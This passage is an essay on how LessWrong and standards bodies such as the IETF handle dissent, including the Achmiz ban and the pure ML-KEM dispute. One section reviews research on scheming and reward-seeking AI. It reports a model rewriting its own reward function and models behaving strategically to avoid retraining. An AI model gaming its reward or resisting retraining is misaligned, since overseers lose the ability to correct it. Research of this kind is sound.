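He considered appointing a panel of judges but decided against it because he thought good judges would be hard to find and panel members, with little at stake, would put in less effort. He preferred to take personal responsibility. An unhappy user can complain to him, try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board to replace him, or leave, but can't appeal further, as they could on an Internet standards list. He asked those who leave to do so "loudly" and give their reasons, so that he wouldn't have to guess why they had gone. In Hirschman's terms, he wanted exit to come with voice. At least one regular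 commenter did as he asked and deactivated his account in protest.

### Davis's reply and the moderators' answers

Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz and a frequent author on the site, replied at a length of 18,000 words. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, Davis (2026) pointed out that Habryka had endorsed the principle that "every individual owns their own judgment of you", and then banned a man largely because his judgements upset people. Habryka had also told unhappy users that there were plenty of other places to talk. Yet in 2017 he had promoted the new LessWrong as a way to bring a scattered community back into a single conversation. (Bitcoin users had a similar argument about whether critics could simply use another forum.)

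Davis also reexamined the comments Habryka had used as evidence. In 2018, Benjamin Hoffman published a post called "Zetetic Explanation", which used yeast to show how to explain things well. Achmiz quoted two passages in which Hoffman complained that schooling is disconnected from ordinary life and praised the skills in time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz added only "Hm." Habryka took this as an accusation that Hoffman had broken some social norm. Davis read it as a substantive objection that adventure fiction is a poor model for teaching real skills.

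It was probably both. A commenter on Davis's post suggested that Achmiz could have asked, "Doesn't this fall apart as soon as we notice you're talking about fiction?" That wording makes the same point without the contempt and would have been easier for Hoffman to answer. The objection could be checked, but Achmiz left Hoffman to work out what it was.

Davis replied to the complaint about the imbalance of effort by saying that nobody has to answer. Readers can downvote a bad question, and they give more karma for a thorough answer than for a question. Authors who dislike a critic can ban him from their own posts, as eight users had done with Achmiz. Davis thought this was enough. Habryka had complained that Achmiz attacked people for using those bans, and a critic of Achmiz similarly argued under Davis's post that a ban isn't much of a remedy if using it brings public accusations of cowardice.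 Davis answered that people may criticise a ban as they may anything else. The two sides disagree about whether authors should be able to avoid a critic without any damage to their own reputations.

Vaniver, a moderator who also sits on the board of the organisation that runs LessWrong, gave the fullest answer. He denied that the team had abandoned the site's founding values. He said correctness still mattered most, but that Achmiz and Davis gave no weight to some real downsides. A forum needs people to keep turning up, and Vaniver thought a minimum standard of courtesy helped it find the truth. He cited the early Royal Society, which he believed had succeeded partly because its members took manners seriously.

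Davis had always credited experiments for the society's success. Another commenter, who had read some of the original sources, offered an account that fits both views, in which the society's etiquette let gentlemen check each other's experiments without implying that anyone had lied. If so, the manners were useful because they made criticism easier. Vaniver admitted that he was relying mainly on one historian, so the example is weak evidence.

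After LessWrong's moderators banned Said Achmiz, a user posted the question "Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?" Habryka removed it from the public listings and moved it to the comments on the ban announcement. He said that many separate posts would restart the whole dispute and take another 100 hours of his time. Davis searched the site's data, found 80 unlisted posts and saw no comparable case among them. But Davis, who is openly contemptuous of the moderators, attacked them and argued against the ban in a full post that readers can still find on LessWrong. Its score was 70 when a list on the site recorded it, compared with 259 for the ban announcement.

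### Did authors really leave?

Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason they didn't post. He had earlier given Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself as examples, along with "dozens of others". Davis collected what authors had said and contacted some of them. Hoffman gave his own account in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025).

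| Author | On the record |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept a post off the site because of Achmiz |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Found his comments sneering and thanked the moderators for the ban |
| DirectedEvolution | Said he made the site worse for them, but opposed site-wide bans on that ground |
| Lucas Gloor | Found his questions off-putting in 2023, but had liked several of his comments a year later |
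| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion of him |
| Jacob Falkovich | Wrote in 2018 that his negative impression had turned positive |
| Benjamin Hoffman | Denied that Achmiz was a major reason for leaving |

Habryka recalled discussing Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019. Alexander didn't remember it but said he trusted Habryka's memory. Yudkowsky did not respond to Davis. Hoffman's case shows how unreliable such memories can be. In an email, he first allowed that the quarrel over yeast might have finally made him leave. After Davis reminded him that he had published 21 more posts over the next two years, he concluded that it hadn't. Hoffman called a ban "stupid", though he also found Achmiz annoying and hadn't got much out of his comments.

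At least one prominent author withheld work, several others disliked Achmiz, and two of Habryka's named examples don't hold up well. Davis concluded that the dozens of examples Habryka didn't name are unreliable too. That may be too harsh, since people complain to moderators in private about things they would never say in public, and those who never posted can't appear on anyone's list. One occasional reader wrote after the ban that fear of Achmiz was about an eighth of the reason they had drifted away.

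Some people wrote more because of Achmiz. A former head of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, said they wanted to publish on LessWrong partly because he might check their drafts. Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even without complaints from prominent authors. If so, the ban rests on Habryka's own reading of the threads.

Better evidence shouldn't be hard to get, since the site's records are mostly public. One could compare how often authors posted before and after Achmiz first argued with them, using similar authors he hadn't argued with as a control. One could also compare the output of the authors he had argued with before and after the August 2025 ban. Neither the moderators nor Davis reported such a study.

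### What a lost objection has to be worth

Even a perfect count of departed authors wouldn't settle whether moderation does more good than harm, because moderation also removes some correct objections. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputed comments, 40 contain a correct objection that nobody else makes, and the other 960 are merely disruptive. Moderators remove 576 of the disruptive comments and 12 of the comments with a correct objection.

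Let D be the cost of leaving one disruptive comment up, and L the cost of losing one correct objection. Moderation pays if

576 × D > 12 × L

or L < 48 × D. It pays only if one lost objection costs less than 48 disruptive comments. If each disruptive comment wastes 25 minutes of an author's time, 48 of them waste 20 hours. Most corrections to a blog post are worth less than that. An objection showing that a widely used safety test doesn't work is worth far more.

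The moderators in this example are good at their job, removing 60% of the disruptive comments and only 30% of the correct objections. If they removed 60% of both, they would lose 24 correct objections instead of 12, and the break-even point would fall from 48 to 24. At the 30% rate, they would find it hard to notice their mistakes, because 576 of the 588 comments they removed were disruptive. Anyone who checked a random sample would conclude that they were right about 98% of the time.

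A ban is less selective because it blocks everything a person would have written. If one in ten of a critic's comments is a correct objection that nobody else would make, and the other nine are disruptive, a ban helps only if the nine do more harm than the one does good. Arnold's remark that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable matters here, although somebody else would often have made a reasonable comment anyway.

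### What heated threads contain

Research on open-source software gives some idea of how much useful discussion moderators might remove along with abuse. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f\*\*k up" Phenomenon*, read 1,545 emails about rejected changes to the Linux kernel. Two thirds of the emails they classed as non-technical contained incivility, most often frustration, name-calling or impatience. They also found that people could be uncivil about any topic, and that there were civil ways to make the same arguments.

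In *How heated is it?* (2022), Ferreira, Adams and Cheng studied all 205 GitHub discussions that maintainers in 79 software projects had locked as "too heated". A third of these discussions contained no incivility, and only 8.82% of the 5,511 comments were uncivil. Most people could therefore no longer add to threads that contained about 5,000 civil comments. Some maintainers may have prevented incivility by locking threads early, which would partly explain the low figure.

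*"Did You Miss My Comment or What?"* (Miller et al., 2022) examined 100 toxic GitHub discussions. Many of the worst comments were demands from entitled users, which a project can usually ignore without losing much. Others were insults that grew out of technical disagreements, and project members wrote some of these. Because the sample was selected for toxicity, it can't show how often technical arguments become toxic.

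These studies make it hard to believe that a heated thread is mostly noise, but they measured tone, not who was right about the code. Nobody can yet replace the invented 40 in 1,000 with a measured figure. Software would be a good place to start measuring, since later bug reports often show whether an angry reviewer was right.

### Money and reputation

Even when a forum leaves an argument up, its author may be penalized for it elsewhere. Much of the money for AI safety research outside the large companies has come from a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A researcher who offends one of them has few other sources of funding. Davis recounts that Habryka himself complained about this in 2024, writing that under Open Philanthropy's influence "the original geeks are being thoroughly ousted".

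The best-known account of such pressure comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk on contested moral assumptions, such as the overriding importance of the far future. It called for a wider range of views and more democratic control. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. Some readers of the paper feared it would cost them or their institutions funding.

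Many forum members welcomed the post. Others suggested that readers of the drafts had objected because they thought the paper was weak. Both explanations could be true, and an author who hears "this isn't good enough to publish" from someone with a grant to protect can't easily tell which applies. A warning about funding doesn't show that any funder would have acted on it, but it can still keep people quiet, as the stories about missed promotions did in Morrison and Milliken's account. Occasionally there is more direct evidence of pressure. Hoffman cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's published account that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor, asked Hoffman's friends to distance themselves publicly from Hoffman because he had criticised effective altruism.

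In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their movement, offering $100,000 in prizes. They received 341 entries and awarded about $120,000. A prize rewards speaking up, which helps people who have a criticism but no time to write it up. It does less for someone who fears losing a career, because a few thousand dollars is small next to a salary and the judges come from the community being criticised. We can infer from the number of entries that many people were willing to criticise the movement, but we can't infer anything about those who weren't.

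### Two technical dissents

Technical objections to mainstream ideas about AI risk have had an easier time. In July 2022, Alex Turner published "Reward is not the optimization target" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many researchers had assumed that an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives it a numerical reward for good behaviour, would come to want reward. It might then seize control of whatever produced the number. Turner argued that this doesn't follow. In a simple version of the training method, the network's parameters θ change after an action a in situation s by

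Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π is the probability that the network gives to the action, α is a small constant and R is the reward. A positive reward makes the network more likely to repeat what it just did. The network need not know that R exists. If a robot gets rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever thoughts led to the binning, and those were probably about rubbish.

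Readers heavily upvoted Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", and LessWrong's annual review later chose it as one of the best of 2022. The main objection was that it proves less than its title suggests. A network that understands its own training and plans to get reward will also get reward, so training can strengthen that motive too. Turner hadn't ruled this out. He claimed only that training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

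Later work has mostly treated the question as open, as Turner wanted. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), for example, lists seeking reward as one of four kinds of motivation that training might produce. Experiments have since shown that training can produce it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, and it then rewrote its own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials. They had never trained it to do that, which counts against a strong reading of Turner's title. But the low rate fits his warning against taking reward-seeking for granted.

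Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised Carlsmith's report itself in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024), which they published on their own website and on LessWrong. A "scheming" AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting this is that far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would lead it to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. For example, there are 1,024 ways to label ten new photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and only one is entirely right. If training picked among these at random, a network would almost never get all ten right, yet good networks routinely do. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so counting the possibilities doesn't reveal which one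 it will find.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He proposed counting the programs that a network could implement and giving simpler ones more weight, which would explain why networks label photographs correctly and could still favour schemers. Carlsmith had also distinguished a strict version of the argument from a hazier one, which says that there are many ways to scheme and that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs a reason. The example of cat and dog photographs seriously weakens the strict version, but has less effect on the hazy one, which doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely. Turner sided with Belrose and Pope a week later in a post called "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong".

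It is harder to say whether this dissent changed anyone's research. By the end of 2024, researchers were reporting experiments in which models behaved strategically to avoid retraining, which gave people something more concrete to argue about than the number of possible goals. The experiments showed that models could behave this way in some circumstances, but not that Hubinger's way of counting was right.

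LessWrong hosted both arguments, and the people being criticised answered them in detail. However, Turner and Pope already had a following there, and Belrose led a research team at the AI group EleutherAI, so none of them needed upvotes from strangers to get a hearing.

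## How standards bodies decide that an objection has been answered

An argument on LessWrong can stay open for years because nobody has to rule on it, but a standards body has to decide sooner because companies want to build products that work together. Someone eventually has to declare that the group has dealt with an objection, often while the objector still insists that it hasn't.

### Rough consensus

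In the IETF, the chairs of each working group decide whether an objection has been answered. They don't hold votes, partly because the IETF has no fixed membership. Anyone who joins a mailing list is a participant, so a company could sign up fifty employees to sway a vote. The IETF publishes its standards and rules as numbered documents called RFCs. The chairs look for "rough consensus", which is only loosely defined in RFC 2418, the document that governs working groups. Under RFC 2418, support from 51% of the group is not enough, and 99% is more than enough.

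Pete Resnick explained the idea more fully in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). He wanted chairs to ask who couldn't live with a proposal, and why, instead of who liked it. The group then has to address each reason, though it doesn't have to accommodate the person who gave it. Suppose an engineer warns that a design will overload small routers. The group could change the design, show that she has miscalculated, or agree with her but decide that the benefits elsewhere are worth some overloaded routers. Any of these would address her objection, but pointing out that a hundred people like the design would not.

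Resnick therefore argued that a group with 100 people in favour and five against might not have rough consensus, if the five have found a flaw that nobody can answer. A group with five in favour and 100 against might have rough consensus, if the 100 came only to be counted and have no unanswered objection.

In principle, the process in RFC 7282 protects a minority technical objection much better than a vote would, but a lot depends on the chair, who decides whether an answer is good enough. Resnick wrote the RFC as advice, so a chair who departs from it doesn't necessarily break a rule.

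### Appeals and moderation

An objector who thinks the chairs judged wrongly can appeal under RFC 2026, which has four steps:

1. The objector discusses the matter with the working group's chairs.
2. If that fails, the objector can go to the area director, who oversees the working groups in one field, such as security, and "shall attempt to resolve the dispute".
3. The next appeal goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors and approves the IETF's standards.
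4. The last goes to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee.

The objector has two months to appeal a decision. The IESG and the IAB may each review the dispute "in a manner of its own choosing", so the rules guarantee a review but not an answer to the technical point.

Chairs can also restrict who speaks. Under the rules in force until early 2026, a chair could suspend a disruptive person's right to post to the group's mailing list for up to 30 days, normally after talking to them privately and warning them publicly. The IESG could revoke posting rights indefinitely, which it had done five times.

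The single policy that replaced these rules in February 2026 began as a working group's draft in 2025. Some supporters thought the existing powers were inadequate, and one said the aim was to stop banning people. Keith Moore, a longtime participant, objected that a new team of moderators would both make the rules and punish people for breaking them. The draft protected anyone who merely expressed a minority opinion, but Moore feared that moderators would treat continuing to argue for one as disruptive. The draft went to a working group last call, when members say whether it is ready to go forward. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who also opposed the draft, counted 15 people who backed it and six who pointed out serious problems.

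### Consensus at ISO and the W3C

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. National standards bodies then vote on the draft.

ISO committees must respond to every comment they receive. IETF chairs have no such duty, and Bernstein has urged the IETF to adopt a similar rule. He argues that people repeat an objection because nobody has officially answered it, and that moderators then treat the repetition as the problem. However, an ISO committee can overrule a lone critic more easily than the IETF can, because one person is seldom an important part of the concerned interests.

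At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages and browsers, one person can block consensus, because a group has consensus only when a substantial number of people support a decision and nobody registers a Formal Objection. The objector should give technical arguments and propose a change that would resolve the objection. The chair can still go ahead without consensus, but a council of people from outside the group then has to rule on the objection and publish its reasons. An IETF objector has to go through successive levels of appeal to get a comparable review.

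### One secret or two

Bernstein and the leaders of the IETF have spent more than a year fighting over a short specification for TLS. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use TLS to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out. For years, most computers used elliptic curves for this. No known method lets an ordinary computer break a well-chosen curve in a reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it once one exists.

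ML-KEM is designed to resist quantum computers as well. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in 2024 after a public competition.

Engineers can add ML-KEM to TLS in two ways. A hybrid establishes one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then combines them into a single key, so an attacker has to break both. "Pure" ML-KEM uses ML-KEM alone. The TLS working group had already adopted the hybrid, which the IESG approved as a Proposed Standard in February 2026. The dispute was over whether to publish a specification for pure ML-KEM too.

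The benefit of pairing depends on what kind of attack turns up:

P(hybrid broken) = P(ML-KEM broken) × P(curves broken, given that ML-KEM is broken)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 4% chance that somebody breaks ML-KEM while a recorded message still matters. If the attack would run on an ordinary computer and elliptic curves would survive it, pairing ML-KEM with the curves cuts the risk to almost nothing. If there is an even chance that the attacker would need a quantum computer, which could break the curves too, the pairing cuts the risk only to 2%. Experts disagree about the real figure, which is much of the reason they disagree about the specification.

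### The adoption call

On 1 April 2025, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, two of the TLS working group's three chairs, asked the group whether it should adopt a draft on pure ML-KEM. The third chair, Deirdre Connolly, stood aside because she had written the draft. Adopting a draft makes it the group's working document but doesn't commit the group to publishing it. Two weeks later the chairs announced that they had consensus.

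Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for the group, later listed 23 people in favour, six against and one ambivalent. Bernstein counted 20 in favour, two more with conditions, and seven against. Most participants supported adoption on either count. But the opponents had given a reason, and under RFC 7282 the chairs needed more than a majority to dismiss it.

Bernstein coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" and designed the elliptic curve in the most common hybrid. His *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026) argues that new schemes fail too often to rely on one alone. Researchers have since broken 48% of the 69 schemes that entered NIST's competition in 2017. One of them, SIKE, had protected tens of millions of real connections in an experiment before researchers found an attack that broke larger SIKE keys in 11 seconds. The users kept their ordinary protection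 because the experimenters had paired SIKE with elliptic curves.

Bernstein coupled this checkable claim with an accusation. He wrote that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was "trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography" and that IETF managers were helping it. He cited the agency's record, including Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number standard with a backdoor. Even being right about the NSA's motives wouldn't show whether ML-KEM is strong enough alone, and the accusation made it harder for the officials he accused to treat his appeal as purely technical.

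### The case for pure ML-KEM

Wouters (2025) eventually answered the main objections in writing. Supporters mostly wanted a specification for buyers who have to follow NIST's standards, including the US and other governments. The draft already had its code points, the numbers by which two computers agree to use it, and some mainstream software supported it. Refusing to publish wouldn't change any of this, while publishing would let the group attach warnings where implementers would see them.

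Wouters also thought the opponents were inconsistent. The IETF still allowed TLS connections that used elliptic curves alone, which a quantum computer would break, so he saw no reason to forbid ML-KEM alone. Once quantum computers arrive, the curves will add little or no security, and people will want to drop them. Nobody knows when that will be, so he preferred to let organisations gain experience and choose their own date. Hybrids also add some complexity, as the group's long arguments over how to combine the two secrets had shown.

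Wouters rejected the suggestion that one state had dictated ML-KEM. He argued that cryptographers from many countries had taken part in NIST's competition, and he knew of no comparable public effort. He added that ML-KEM had no known basic flaw, and he found it odd to demand an urgent move to post-quantum algorithms while warning that they might be broken.

His last point was probably his weakest. A person can reasonably fear both that a quantum computer will break elliptic curves and that somebody will break ML-KEM, and that person should want the pair. The opponents were asking for protection against an unknown flaw, so they didn't need to identify a known one. His comparison with curves used alone was stronger, because it showed that the IETF publishes specifications for things it wouldn't recommend to everyone.

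John Mattsson, who works on telecom networks, gave the group a more concrete use. Some network equipment drops a connection if its first message doesn't fit in one packet. ML-KEM-768 takes 1,184 bytes and the usual hybrid adds only 32 more, but both can be too big. The smaller ML-KEM-512 takes 800 bytes and fits. Mattsson acknowledged that a hybrid built on it would also have fit, at 832 bytes. But the group hadn't standardised one, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had already shipped the pure version. He thought a new hybrid would reach much of the infrastructure too late for the 2030 deadlines.

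*NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST confirmed in October 2026 that hybrids can get through its certification process. This weakens the compliance argument, because buyers bound by NIST's rules don't necessarily need pure ML-KEM. But NIST also deprecated elliptic curves after 2030, which strengthens the argument and fits Wouters's view that the curves will eventually be dropped.

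### Two hundred days to an answer

Bernstein complained to the chairs on the day they announced consensus. Wouters replied the next day with his own view of the substance, and the chairs stood by their decision. Until November, no one above the chairs ruled on whether that decision was right.

| Date in 2025 | What Bernstein did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Complained to the area directors | Wouters declined to process the complaint |
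| 12 August | Appealed to the IESG | The IESG denied the appeal on 1 October and gave him 14 days to refile |
| 6 October | Refiled without a disputed paragraph | Wouters refused the next day because of the format |
| 13 October | Refiled in the required format | Wouters refused again |
| 15 October | Appealed to the IESG again | The IESG told Wouters to rule on the consensus question |

Wouters first refused Bernstein's complaint for two reasons. Bernstein's email filter could prompt unknown senders to agree to a possible $250 charge, and his complaint denied the IETF permission to publish modified versions of it. In its reply, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found that the filter was no reason to refuse a complaint. But everyone who contributes to the IETF has to let it copy and adapt what they submit, and the IESG thought Wouters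 was entitled to ask whether Bernstein accepted this before going further.

Bernstein had also demanded that officials discuss his complaint only in public. The IESG answered that its rules require it to publish decisions and the reasons for them, but not every conversation that led to them. It considered private discussion vital because people speak more frankly and can change their minds. That is a decent reason, and it resembles the case for anonymous polls that Morrison and Milliken's work supports, because privacy also helps officials who have doubts.

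The handling of the format dispute is harder to defend. Wouters relied on an IESG statement dated 1 October, the day of the denial, and Bernstein said he could find no announcement of it from before he refiled. The denial itself had mentioned a statement on appeals, so he had some warning. But by then he had been trying for four months to get an answer, which the IESG later gave in one sentence.

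That sentence came on 31 October. The IESG (2025) decided that one question remained "unresolved", which was whether the chairs had been right to find rough consensus. It blamed Bernstein for never putting the question concisely and without "procedural complications", but asked Wouters to answer it for the community's benefit. Wouters replied within ten hours of the IESG's email and agreed with the chairs. To him, the remaining reasons against publication seemed to rest on "personal opinions of risk and trust" that not everyone in the group accepted as fact.

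Two hundred days had passed since the adoption. Bernstein complained that Wouters hadn't answered his points one by one, hadn't defined consensus, and wasn't independent because he had taken a position in April. The IESG followed its usual practice in having the area director handle the dispute. But an appeal is supposed to go to a second person, and this one went back to someone who had already taken a public position.

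Even so, the group had heard the objection itself in April, and Wouters restated it fairly and gave reasons for overruling it, so it would be misleading to call it suppressed. Bernstein did have trouble getting his objection to the *process* heard.

### The failed last call and the disputed one

Four days after the ruling, the chairs asked whether the draft was ready for publication. In December, Salowey and Turner (2025) concluded on the list that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is." The largest group wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes first, and a "small, but vocal" number wanted no document. The chairs told Connolly to add text on the reasons to prefer hybrids, after which they would ask again.

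The group held another last call in February 2026, and Wouters reminded the list that it was about the new text. He said the draft had passed in November on condition that the group add a clarification, and he now wanted to hear whether it satisfied the people who had asked for it. He promised that the document would not go to the RFC editor until the IESG had ruled on Bernstein's appeal.

Kobeissi (2026), a cryptographer who had worked on formal proofs about TLS, pointed out that the December message recorded no consensus, which did not amount to passing. If he was right, every earlier objection was still open. Wouters had a practical reason for his narrower version. People had already stated their views on whether to publish at all, he had heard of nobody changing them, and repeating them wouldn't improve the text. But his version summarised the chairs' decision poorly and favoured the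 side that had failed to get consensus.

Kobeissi also made several objections that anyone could check. The draft allowed implementers to reuse ML-KEM keys within the "bounds" given in NIST's standard, FIPS 203, but he wrote that FIPS 203 contains no such bounds. The proofs he had helped write assumed a fresh key for every connection, so they didn't straightforwardly cover reuse. He could also find no record that the group had asked its own formal analysis panel to review the change.

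Kobeissi asked the chairs to treat his concerns as a "blocking objection". David Adrian, who supported the draft, replied that rough consensus is not based on vetoes. Kobeissi agreed, but said he wanted an answer, not a veto. Both were right, because under RFC 7282 an unanswered technical point can block a document but one person's refusal to agree can't.

In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), Bernstein counted 22 statements against publication in February and 21 for it. Wouters's list from the adoption call had six against and 23 for. The 22 didn't all want the same thing. Mattsson, for example, had backed adoption but made his support conditional on removing the text on key reuse. A chair who answered his objection could fairly count him as a supporter, which is one reason not to settle such matters by counting.

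### Moderating Bernstein

While these appeals were pending, the chairs consulted Wouters and, on 17 October 2025, put Bernstein's messages under moderation for 30 days "due to disruptive behavior". That period covered roughly the first half of the November last call. A similar decision in November cited an IESG statement about legal notices, because Bernstein had been adding text to his emails that limited what the IETF could do with them.

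When Roman Danyliw, the IETF's chair, accepted one of Bernstein's appeals in December, he said that the IESG's lawyers could decide whether to accept a message with such a notice, but that the volunteers who run a mailing list have no lawyers. He ignored the notice in that case but warned that moderators might treat repeated notices as disruption. This kind of reason is unrelated to lattices, and Bernstein could have addressed it by deleting a paragraph, as he did in October.

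Bernstein called the moderation censorship. He complained that the chairs blocked copies of his appeals that he sent to the list in December and January. He said they also blocked his April 2026 objection to a related draft on digital signatures, and in mid-2026 they were still calling his messages disruptive. If this is accurate, the chairs blocked an answer to a question they had asked the whole group. They received the objection, but other participants couldn't read it or reply.

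Bernstein was difficult for the chairs to deal with. He accused named people of corruption, sent very long complaints, and disputed nearly every procedural step. A volunteer could spend weeks on him alone. Habryka gave a similar reason for banning Achmiz from LessWrong. Bernstein could at least appeal, though only to the people he was accusing.

### Seven in ten

The group held three last calls, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026). A ruling in July 2026 found enough support to move forward, citing support from "roughly 7/10" of selected participants. The officials responsible refused to publish the analysis behind that figure.

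There can be good reasons to select participants. Resnick's hundred newcomers who come only to be counted should not outweigh five people who have done the work, and both objectors and companies can recruit newcomers. But a selection that nobody else can inspect gives people reason to suspect that the officials chose the participants to get the answer they wanted. The larger problem is that seven in ten is a head count, which doesn't show that anyone answered the other three people's objections.

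The chairs had already reasoned this way about the signature draft. When people challenged their finding of consensus in May, the chairs cited a ratio of almost four to one and said that it fell between RFC 2418's 51% and 99%. Bernstein counted 37 to 14 when he included objections from before the last call. Even Kobeissi, who had disagreed with Bernstein and backed the draft, wrote, "I voted *for* this draft and even I'm surprised there was consensus." The IESG approved the draft on 8 July (*Document Action*, 2026).

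Chairs may fall back on ratios because getting an agreed answer to every objection takes so long. In a group where every answer produces another objection, it may never happen. RFC 2418 mentions percentages, so the practice has some basis in the rules, but relying on ratios gives up most of the protection that Resnick described.

### What the objectors won

The objectors changed the draft but didn't stop it. Connolly's September 2026 working copy of *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* no longer has the passage allowing key reuse, with its doubtful reference to FIPS 203, or the motivation section that Kobeissi had called circular. Connolly now notes that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its parts is unbroken, and tells implementers to weigh their own needs before choosing. Kobeissi had also complained about missing analysis, and seems to have since supplied some himself.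 Connolly cites his 2026 formal analysis as evidence that replacing the older key exchange with a scheme like ML-KEM preserves TLS's security properties.

The document also has a lower status than the hybrid. The IETF would publish it as an Informational RFC, off the standards track, and mark it "N" in the official list of TLS options, which means the IETF has not said whether it is suitable. Some participants wanted "D", for discouraged, but according to slides presenting the draft, this would put ML-KEM in the same group as long-broken ciphers such as RC4 and DES.

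None of this gave the strongest opponents what they wanted. The September text has no plain statement that most people should prefer the hybrid, although the chairs had asked in December for text explaining why they should. Many buyers will also never look up the "N" in the table. Eric Rescorla, the editor of the TLS 1.3 standard, wrote in April 2026 that many people treat an RFC from the working group as an endorsement even when it carries an "N".

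The IESG asked the whole IETF for final comments in its *Last Call* (2026), which ran from 30 July to 13 August. Bernstein was heard this time, and wrote seven of the 20 replies in the thread on the TLS list. The IESG planned to decide within a few weeks but had apparently announced no decision by early December. Connolly's September version was still a draft.

### What the late-2026 disclosures change

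On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. One describes a new way a quantum computer could attack the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM relies on. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

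Cryptographers who had studied the results beforehand explained them in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At present, the attack on ML-KEM would take vastly more work than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break ML-KEM-512, the smallest version. Ryan (2026) likewise concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

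A lattice of this kind has k components, each of size n. The result matters because, for a fixed k, the new attack takes about n^(log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent, which grows much more slowly than the exponential number cryptographers had expected. The attack gains most as n grows, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises k to get stronger. The review group expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether any will reduce the computation needed to break ML-KEM.

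Somebody has found a surprising weakness in the mathematics behind ML-KEM, but pairing ML-KEM with elliptic curves would add no protection against this attack. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and far smaller ones could break the curves. In the formula for the hybrid, the chance that the curves are broken given this attack on ML-KEM is therefore practically 1. So the discovery doesn't support Bernstein's objection, although it first appears to.

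The indirect support for hybrids is better. Anthropic's model found a way to exploit the structure of these lattices that specialists had missed, so there may also be undiscovered attacks that don't need a quantum computer. Some faster ones already exist in theory. The review group notes that researchers have used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, to attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time without a quantum computer. Elliptic curves would be a useful backup if such attacks became practical. The group encouraged hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. That description fits the hybrids Bernstein had been asking for, but it also fits ML-KEM paired with another post-quantum scheme, and only the second kind could help against a quantum attack.

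The next disclosure may support the opposite conclusion. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

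The companies didn't name the algorithms. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter of 7 December, adds that they haven't said what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one elliptic curve, P-256, in March 2027. A flaw in elliptic curves is therefore an obvious possibility, but Chrome's decision concerns signatures on a curve that the most common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, doesn't use. Chrome and Mozilla still advise websites to turn on that hybrid.

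If ordinary computers can break every kind of elliptic curve, the hybrid's elliptic-curve backup adds little, and pure ML-KEM would be nearly as safe. If the weakness affects only P-256, or something other than curves, the usual hybrid keeps its full value. Either way, the hybrid would be no easier to break than ML-KEM alone, apart from bugs in the extra code. A practical attack on curves would make it urgent to deploy ML-KEM in some form, which nobody in the dispute opposed.

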